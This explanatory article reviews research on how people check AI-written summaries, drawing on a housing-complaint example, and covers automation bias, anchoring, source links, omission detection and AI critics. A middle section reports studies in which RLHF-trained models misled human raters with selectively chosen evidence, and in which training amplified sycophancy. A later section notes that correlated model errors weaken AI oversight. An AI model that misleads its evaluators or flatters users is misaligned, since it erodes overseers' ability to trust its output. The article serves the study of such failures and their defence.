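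Zhang, Feng and Zhou cannot tell whether reviewers forgave the errors or never saw them. Suppose people reject any summary in which they notice an error, but notice each error only 60% of the time. They will reject 60% of summaries with one error and 84% of those with two, so their verdicts will partly follow the average even though they are trying to apply the strict rule. Whether reviewers forgive errors or miss them, asking the officer for a verdict on each sentence or claim seems better than offering one "approve" button for the page, though it would not help with omissions.

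### Training on human approval

The catch rate also depends on how developers trained the tool. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which refines a model using people's ratings, removes hedges. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If raters overlook certain errors, this training does little to remove them and may even reward them.

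*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that are long out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it.

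The training made people approve more outputs but barely made the outputs more accurate. The researchers then looked at cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, and counted how often people accepted the wrong output:

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
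| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to about 35%. At those rates, about 59 of 90 faulty summaries would pass instead of 37. Participants put in no less effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Some of its evidence was genuine text picked selectively from the passage, so a reviewer who looked it up would find it there.

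For a while, researchers cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training was far from ordinary. It cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of examples the model did not have enough information to work out the answer. The model that supplied the ratings was never given the passage. Since neither model could determine which answers were right, the training could reward little besides sounding right.

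Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaining approval at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. Wen's team replied that it had left information out deliberately, because real raters seldom have time to check a long text.

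The human results still show what happened to reviewers when a model that could not give correct answers had learned to sound correct. The critique removes the reason to assume that every model trained on human ratings behaves this way, though it accepts that the risk is plausible. The same condition is easy to imagine in a council, where officers might give summaries a thumbs-up without opening the file and the supplier might train the tool on those ratings. The tool would then learn from people who could not tell whether the summaries were accurate.

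More recent work concentrates on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how training on human ratings can increase it. If raters even slightly prefer answers that accept the premise of the question, the reward model trained on their ratings learns to score agreement highly, and training the language model to maximize those scores makes it more sycophantic. The paper also derives a correction that keeps the language model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before this training. Without such a correction, training on ratings could make a tool more likely to accept the premise of a loaded request, such as one for a summary of "the tenant's failure to allow access".

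## How people behave when they check AI text

A reviewer who could find a fault may still not look for one, especially when the summary sounds plausible and other files are waiting. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people treat a machine's output. Most involve a single recommendation, such as a diagnosis, and only a few involve summaries.

### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output without checking it. For example, the officer reads about the cancelled visit and counts it against the tenant without opening the log. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not alert them. Here, the summary leaves out the message of 3 February, so the officer never asks how long the landlord has known about the gutter.

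Parasuraman and Manzey gave the classic account of automation bias in 2010. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that this account links it to complacency, the failure to keep watching a machine that usually works. On this account, both come from how people direct their attention and make decisions. Someone with several tasks tends to neglect the ones a machine is handling. People also avoid mental effort, so they accept a plausible answer when working out their own would take longer. Other researchers treat the two as separate because they arise in different circumstances.

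Romeo and Conti discuss an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found automation bias even in people with only one task. Mental load mattered more than the number of tasks, especially the difficulty of verifying the machine's output. An officer with one file and a free afternoon may therefore still accept the summary if verifying it means searching 40 pages.

Romeo and Conti's systematic review covers 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, on tasks from reading heart traces to choosing job applicants. None of the tasks they list was checking a summary. A summary makes many claims at once and also leaves things out, so the effects may differ in size when people check one. Matzen and colleagues (2024) tested omissions in AI-assisted image search. People found it harder to notice when the AI had missed an object than when it had marked something wrongly.

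### Anchoring

Automation bias can lead an officer to skip the file, and even an officer who reads every page can be affected by anchoring, the tendency to favor the first answer seen. If the summary starts by giving condensation as the cause of a damp wall, the officer may treat the contractor's statement that it is "probably" condensation as confirmation and pay little attention to the tenant's remark that the wall is wettest after rain.

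In a study reviewed by Romeo and Conti, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong than those who saw it afterward. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared showing radiologists and cardiologists an AI's advice before and after they made their own diagnosis. Seeing the advice first improved diagnoses overall, but it also made the doctors more likely to be swayed by wrong advice.

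Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also caused problems. Some doctors stuck to their initial answer when the AI disagreed. Agreement could also lead doctors to trust the AI too much later. A reviewer who reads the file before the summary can likewise anchor on their first impression, although that impression at least comes from the file.

Distrusting AI advice does not always stop people from relying on it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it.

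### Two experiments with summaries

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tool that drafts the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts a patient's stay. For each of 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, the study compared the AI's draft with the one the patient's own doctors had written.

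Ten residents, doctors still in specialist training, read a patient's record for 10 minutes and then had 3 minutes to improve a draft, without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written it. They changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the doctors' drafts.

Eight attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI versions as more complete but less accurate. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in accuracy. They preferred the doctors' version in 52 and the AI's in 19, and in 43 of the 52 the difference was slight.

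William Small, the lead author, warned in an interview for *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) that AI can convince clinicians its text is correct, and that busy people are especially prone to automation bias. He may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because residents could defer to a machine only if they guessed that one had written the draft. They may have trusted the draft because it was polished, regardless of who they thought wrote it.

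A simpler explanation is that the AI drafts contained more errors before editing. Suppose an AI draft has four errors, a doctor's draft has two, and the resident catches half of them in each. The AI version ends up with two errors and the doctor's with one, although the resident checked both equally well. Small and colleagues had the attending physicians rate accuracy only after the editing, so we can't tell from their results what share of the errors the residents caught.

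Less editing does not necessarily mean less checking, because the team had designed the tool's prompt around the same quality standard that the residents were editing towards, so the AI drafts were closer to that standard from the start. The tool also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date and could not take in a long record at once. It therefore summarised summaries, and often put events in the wrong order. The hospital has since moved to newer models and linked each fact to the clinical note behind it. Even so, the study shows that ten minutes with the record and three minutes of editing were not enough to remove all the errors.

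In the other experiment, described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, researchers at Boston University warned some students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then used it for both kinds of task. Those who had been warned were significantly more likely to verify the summaries, but not the maths, which few students verified.

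Some students said they already trusted AI with maths, and some said they checked less because of the time limit. A warning may work best where people already have doubts. If so, telling housing officers that "AI can make mistakes" might lead them to check the summary's account of the quarrel but not its dates, which seem like something a computer would get right. The article describes how often students checked but gives no figures, and it doesn't report how many errors they found.

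Relying on summaries may also leave a reviewer with less knowledge to check them against. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports on seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and health. Those who used chatbot digests learned faster than those who searched the web, but gained shallower knowledge and fewer concrete facts. An officer who takes over a colleague's file and starts with the summary could also end up with a shallower knowledge of the file.

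### Checking values against a table

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), participants compared claims with their sources, though the study did not use summaries. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' emissions reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions such as business travel.) Participants marked each value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, which let them control the errors.

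They varied three things at random:

- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants who rejected a value either had to type in the right one or did not.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value. People judged about two thirds of them correctly. Someone who rejected all seven without looking would have scored 57%.

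How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of values with a mistake such as a mixed-up digit, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying a rule about which emissions counted, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In the housing file, deciding whether a text message counts as notice of a repair is like applying the emissions rule, while counting appointments is like spotting a wrong digit.

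Having to type in the right value made people reject fewer values, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step (68%) than without it (66%), but was the same when Beck and colleagues accounted for differences between participants. In signal detection terms, the extra work changed people's criterion (how readily they rejected a value) but not their sensitivity (how well they told correct values from wrong ones). The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* presents the result as a failure of checking, and omits that people also rejected fewer correct values and were no less accurate overall.

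The two arrangements are equally accurate, but their errors can differ in how much harm they do. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a sentence about an asylum applicant's second arrest, someone has to check the transcript again, whereas the applicant may lose the claim if the reviewer wrongly accepts a summary that omits the arrest. An extra step that reduces false alarms but misses more errors is a poor choice there.

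Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three values had a meaningful effect. The result for the first three values conflicts with an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), described in Romeo and Conti's review, where people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Three tables may be too few to change anyone's opinion of AI, or participants may have judged each table on its own.

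Attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong values. Sceptics rejected more correct values, but were still more accurate overall. Scientific American reports a similar result from a study at Lancaster University, in which people classified images with guidance that was right half the time. People who were more enthusiastic about AI did worse when they thought the guidance came from AI, but not when they thought it came from humans.

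The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so hiring sceptics might not reproduce the effect. The task was also easier than most reviews, because the table was on the same screen as the claim and four in seven values were wrong, which gave participants good reason to stay alert.

### Cognitive surrender

People rely on AI even more readily when they have asked it for an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of forming one's own. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning.

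A preprint describes three experiments using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made a chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants could consult or ignore the chatbot.

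In the first experiment, of 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without a chatbot, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

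The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway. Participants without it got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% with access to it is a fairer measure. Participants consulted it only about half the time, so accuracy probably fell by closer to 27 points on the puzzles where they did.

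People with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over its right and wrong answers. That was more than people without it solved, so following it was not foolish. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, but the average gain does not help a person whose own case gets a wrong answer.

The participants didn't have to check anything and had no document to check against. They were more like an officer who asks the tool "When did the landlord first know?" and uses the reply than one who compares a draft with the file. The rise in confidence may matter more for reviewers, because someone who already feels sure has little reason to open the file.

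### Time pressure and high stakes

In some experiments, people relied more on AI when they were hurried. Cao and colleagues (2023), as described in Romeo and Conti's review, varied how long 40 people could look at a problem before seeing an AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. Less time to decide strengthened anchoring on the AI's suggestion, while more time beforehand encouraged people to trust their own judgement. People resisted the suggestions better in a spatial reasoning task, even when short of time.

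In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it didn't make people who consulted the chatbot more trusting. They followed 72% of its wrong answers with the limit and 75% without it.

A deadline can harm a review in the same way, because an officer with no time to open the file cannot compare the summary with it. Suppose looking up a claim takes two minutes and reading the whole file takes an hour. An officer with ten minutes can check five of the summary's ten claims but has no time left to look for omissions, so the message of 3 February can stay missing even if the officer does not trust the tool at all.

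Higher stakes seem to do little to stop people from deferring to a machine. Scientific American describes a simulation in which people classified images as showing civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgements most of the time, although they appeared to take the task seriously.

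Personal responsibility doesn't guarantee a check either. The same article cites a database of more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors, many of them invented precedents in lawyers' filings. One Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat the mistake and cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers checked properly, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the database. But Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of responsibility directly in an experiment on choosing job candidates, which Romeo and Conti review. Emphasising responsibility did not significantly increase how thoroughly people checked the AI's recommendations. Requiring someone to sign a summary may therefore establish who is to blame for errors without making them read it more carefully.

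### Rejecting correct output

Reviewers can also trust a tool too little. One of the values in Beck and colleagues' experiment was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. If they had been editing a record, the rest would have replaced a correct figure or sent it back.

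Beck and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than humans. An officer who catches the tool inventing a cancelled visit may then distrust its accurate sentence about the gutter.

Some people accept or reject output according to what they already believe. In a study covered by Romeo and Conti's review, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to use an algorithm's scores to help decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score and end the contract if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. The researchers found no general tendency to follow the algorithm. In two other studies in the review, one with 124 police officers, people also favoured advice that matched their own view.

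Romeo and Conti reply that these studies can't account for people who follow wrong advice despite their doubts, as Gaube's radiologists did. Both patterns could occur in one review. An officer who thinks the tenant is difficult might approve "The tenant remains dissatisfied" without checking it, then search the file for a reason to delete the message of 3 February. The officer would be trusting one sentence too much and another too little, and both errors would skew the record toward the officer's existing view of the tenant.

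People sometimes trust AI text less for reasons other than prejudice. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%, although they scored the two similarly for correctness. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness, which may explain the difference in trust.

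### Expertise and training

Experts resist wrong advice better than novices, but it still lowers their accuracy substantially. According to Romeo and Conti, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists AI-generated scores for mammograms. Wrong scores cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Bond and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern when 30 doctors read heart traces with a computer's diagnosis beside them. Wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology specialists in training, and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

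In the mammogram experiment, more experienced radiologists made fewer errors of commission but a similar number of errors of omission. If the same holds for summaries, a senior officer would be better than a new recruit at rejecting an unsupported claim but no better at noticing that something is missing.

Training in the subject seems to help. In an experiment with 210 nurses and doctors, Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that those with training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice about wounds. Dikmen and Burns (2022) found that students assessing loan applications relied less on an AI's wrong predictions when they were given some knowledge of lending.

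Training about AI has a weaker record. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had final-year school students solve maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limitations. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not reduce this. Kupfer's participants did check more thoroughly after learning that the AI could make errors. But in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), giving radiologists positive or negative information about AI beforehand made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

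A little knowledge of AI may even be harmful. In a study of 9,000 people identifying aircraft, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, and those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much. Only people with extensive knowledge relied on it about the right amount. A half-day course could plausibly move a cautious officer into the group that relies on AI too much.

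Expertise can also fade. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study of 67 people in which those who relied on AI to verify facts became worse at detecting misinformation without it. Officers who learned the job by reading whole files may check summaries better than colleagues who have only worked from summaries.

### When people checked well

Shaw and Nave produced the clearest improvement in their third experiment. About half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot. The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

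| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When they received pay and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% otherwise. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the chatbot was wrong, they still scored about 19 points lower than they did without it.

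The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no effect on its own, which suggests that feedback had the larger effect, although their bonus was small and few people could win it. When errors are rare, feedback after every item could strengthen the low-prevalence effect.

Effort also helped, provided people spent it on verification. In the experiment on choosing job candidates, those who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Time alone is a poor measure of effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, the time people took had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct values.

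People came closest to reliable checking when the claim was specific, the source was in front of them and they knew what would count as an error. An officer can create some of these conditions for the housing file by reading the tenant's ten pages before the summary and writing down the date the tenant first reported the gutter. The officer can then quickly check whether the summary gives the same date for when the landlord first knew. The officer cannot arrange feedback alone, but the council could send a case back to whoever approved the summary when a complaint or an appeal reveals an error.

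## Aids to checking: source links, flagged gaps and a second AI

Software can create some of the conditions that helped people check well in experiments. It can open the source page for a sentence, list facts missing from the summary, or criticise the summary before the reviewer reads it. But each aid does part of the reviewer's work, and the reviewer may rely on the software even when it does that part badly.

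### Links to the source

A source link connects a sentence in the summary to the passage that should support it. In the housing file, the officer could click on "The tenant cancelled the visit on 14 May", go to the landlord's log and see that it gives no reason. If each look-up takes 30 seconds instead of two minutes, the officer can check all ten claims in five minutes.

Source links help reviewers catch unsupported claims, wrong numbers and dropped qualifiers. They don't help with omissions, because a point left out of the summary has no link. If the software counted links by party, the counts could hint at slant. An officer who saw six links to the landlord's pages and two to the tenant's would know to read the tenant's pages next.

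Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested how much of the source people need to see. An AI extracted five answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, from each of three articles about threatened animals. The researchers then replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, for instance giving Alberta as the location of a Scottish study, so that about 30% were wrong. They asked 162 members of the public to judge each answer.

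One group could open the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
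| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them, assuming exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. Passages cut the time taken by more than a quarter with no significant loss of accuracy, though people who saw them rejected more correct answers. Explanations saved the most time, but people who read them missed about 60% of the errors.

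Overall accuracy hides this, because someone who accepts nearly everything will usually be right when most answers are right. If only 9% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been right about 93% of the time and the full-article group about 89%. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would then choose the explanations, even though people using them caught the fewest errors.

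On these estimates, the three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (*d′* was between 1.8 and 2.0). They differed mainly in their criterion. Explanations made people much more reluctant to call an answer wrong.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but the prompt for the explanations asked that AI to justify the answer. Sometimes the AI explained why the answer was wrong anyway. The result is therefore better evidence about asking a tool to defend its summary than about asking it to look for faults.

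Passages may also work less well for summaries than the table suggests, because many sentences in a summary combine several facts. "The tenant reported the problem more than once", for example, could depend on three different pages. When an answer combined several facts, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but that difference was not statistically significant.

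The software in the experiment searched for paragraphs using the words of the answer, so it could miss a passage that contradicts the answer in different words. A search for "cancelled the visit on 14 May" would find the landlord's log but might miss a text message that reads "nobody came today".

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Google DeepMind. People verified sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output, and the comparison covered the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence scores.

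Only the search results with quoted evidence improved accuracy significantly. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the assistant was right, but significantly reduced it when the assistant was wrong.

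The benefit of the evidence also faded in a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them with the sentences that were hard for the assistant, and seeing its full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. A council that tests an aid on new officers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

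### Comparing the summary with the source, fact by fact

Even with a link, the officer has to judge whether the page supports the sentence, but software can attempt that comparison first. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype built for lawyers. A deposition is a transcript of sworn testimony taken before a trial, and can run to hundreds of pages.

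The prototype works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript as separate sentences, each with page and line numbers.
2. A model marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary.
3. It checks whether each citation in the summary is accurate and gives enough support.

In one example, a summary valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited lines contained the sum but did not mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. The lawyer sees the warning next to the highlighted transcript and decides what to change.

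The prototype can also compare two summaries of the same transcript, highlighting the facts that appear in both, in only one, or in neither. The last group is especially useful because a lawyer could not find those facts by reading the two summaries side by side.

Because this method starts from the source, it can expose omissions as well as unsupported claims, but only omissions of facts that the model extracted in the first step. If the model misses the message on page 36 of the housing file, the list of missing facts won't include it either. The list could also be very long. The nine transcripts that Farzi and colleagues used average about 3,760 lines, and any summary has to leave out most of what they contain. For now, the lawyer has to decide which missing facts matter, though the researchers would like to let users mark some as vital.

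Farzi and colleagues report no user study or accuracy test, so they don't show whether the extracted facts are complete, whether the labels are right, or whether lawyers find more errors or finish sooner. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced their editing time. A good aid would have both effects, but they could also appear if the experts had started checking less.

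### Flagging likely omissions

OmitEHR, the program for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, ranks the long list. It learns what belongs in a summary from those that doctors wrote before language models were widely used. Lin and colleagues had a language model label every sentence of the patients' notes by whether the doctor's summary stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A smaller model then learned to predict, from a sentence and the surrounding record, whether a doctor would include that sentence's content.

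For a new patient, OmitEHR scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the 100 highest-scoring ones. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of these, and the program lists those the summary doesn't cover, starting with the highest-scoring.

In the comparison system, a language model scored the importance of every sentence instead. Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's top ten sentences and this system's top ten for 25 hospital stays, without knowing which system had flagged each sentence.

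| | OmitEHR | Language-model pipeline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Omissions confirmed by at least one clinician, per summary | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Omissions confirmed by both clinicians, per summary | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Stays with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. The reviewer's time costs more, but ten sentences are much quicker to read than a whole record. About four of the ten sentences seemed important to neither clinician.

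These results show how many of the flags were right, not what share of all omissions OmitEHR found. Measuring that share would have required clinicians to read whole records. An AI-written note also explained the context of each flagged sentence, which may have influenced the clinicians. Lin and colleagues included no sentences known to be unimportant, so we can't tell how readily the clinicians said yes. Since this applied to both systems, the difference between them is more reliable than the totals.

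OmitEHR is also limited because it learns from what doctors included, even where they should have included something else. Suppose a council trained a similar tool on old housing files, and its officers had usually recorded contractors' reports but not tenants' text messages. The tool would learn to treat text messages as unimportant and would probably not flag page 36. The council would also need thousands of files that people had summarised without AI, and it would stop producing these once AI drafted every record.

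### A second AI as critic

The use of AI critics to help people check summaries goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on human-written critiques of short summaries. Each summary covered one topic in a longer text, such as the setting of a story.

People then looked for flaws in summaries of texts of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, either unaided or with eight critiques from the model. They could adopt a critique with one click and edit it. Some summaries came from the same model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

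With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. The share of AI-written summaries in which they found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%. In the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, up from 27%. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, which is where reviewers need the most help.

Still, people with critiques missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They also made more invalid criticisms, because they made more criticisms overall and about the same share were valid (71% with critiques, 73% without). In the misleading summaries, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, or roughly one more invalid criticism for every two more valid ones.

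OpenAI replaced these models long ago, and current critics are probably much better. But summarising tools have improved too, and Saunders and colleagues found that summaries by more capable models were harder to criticise. They also found signs that a model may recognise that a summary is flawed but fail to explain the flaw in a critique. An officer should not treat a lack of criticism as evidence that a summary is sound.

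### How help can make people worse at finding errors

Suppose the second AI's criticism is that the summary should say more about the laundry because condensation is the likely cause of the damp. The criticism is fluent and cites the contractor's report. If the officer accepts it, the summary becomes longer and more slanted, and the officer feels the check was thorough. A wrong criticism can do more harm than none because it draws attention away from the real fault.

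In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how AI help affects people when the AI is wrong. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, which ranged from factual puzzles to whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. One kind of help gave people three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. The other used Gemini to split a question into smaller parts and answer the ones it was confident about.

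Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But on questions that Sonnet had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its help, and on questions that Gemini had got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Help improved people's accuracy on questions that the models had got right, where people had least to add.

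Offering alternatives did not prevent this. In one set of questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the list included the right one, people who picked from the list chose correctly only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. But the pattern fits the experiments by Irons and Jain, which randomly assigned or separated their groups.

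Saunders's critic helped people find errors, while these assistants made errors harder to correct, probably because the critic only looked for faults and the assistants proposed or defended answers. A critic for the housing file should therefore point to a sentence and a page, without offering a replacement sentence or an overall verdict on the summary.

### Why two models can miss the same fault

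Buying the critic from a different company may help a council avoid some of these problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same errors if they shared a developer or underlying architecture. But accurate models also shared more errors, whoever made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

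One plausible reason is that developers train their models on similar text with similar methods. If both models have learned to give a contractor's report more weight than a text message, both may overlook page 36. They also read the same file, three quarters of which comes from the landlord.

Even a second AI of a different type may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" at judging text against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The researchers could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers.

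Several AI critics who agree are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

The same reasoning applies to two checkers. If each misses a share *m* of the faulty summaries, the share that both miss is

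$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two checkers each missed 40% of the 90 faulty summaries in the earlier batch, and their misses were independent, about 14 would get past both. Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and about 0.41 between unaided people and a model. At those correlations, about 27 would get past two models, and about 23 would get past a person and a model. The correlations come from other tasks, so these counts are only illustrative, but they suggest that a person would catch more of a model's misses than a second model would.

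That advantage depends on the person forming a separate view. In Shi's data, people's errors overlapped more with the model's once they had its help. Models can lose their independence too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines AI judges that see an earlier score before giving their own. In the case where the researchers tried both a warning and an instruction to reason step by step, neither reduced the earlier score's influence. The critic should therefore receive the file and the summary, but not another model's verdict on the summary.

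### Checking only the uncertain claims

Some tools could also show a confidence level for each claim, so that the reviewer checks the doubtful ones first. Jain and colleagues tested a similar approach on 1,918 sentences, sending the 280 least certain to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's evidence.

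Those 280 sentences were 15% of the total and contained about 47% of the AI's errors. Checking only those sentences was an efficient use of reviewers' time, but more than half of the errors were in sentences that no person checked.

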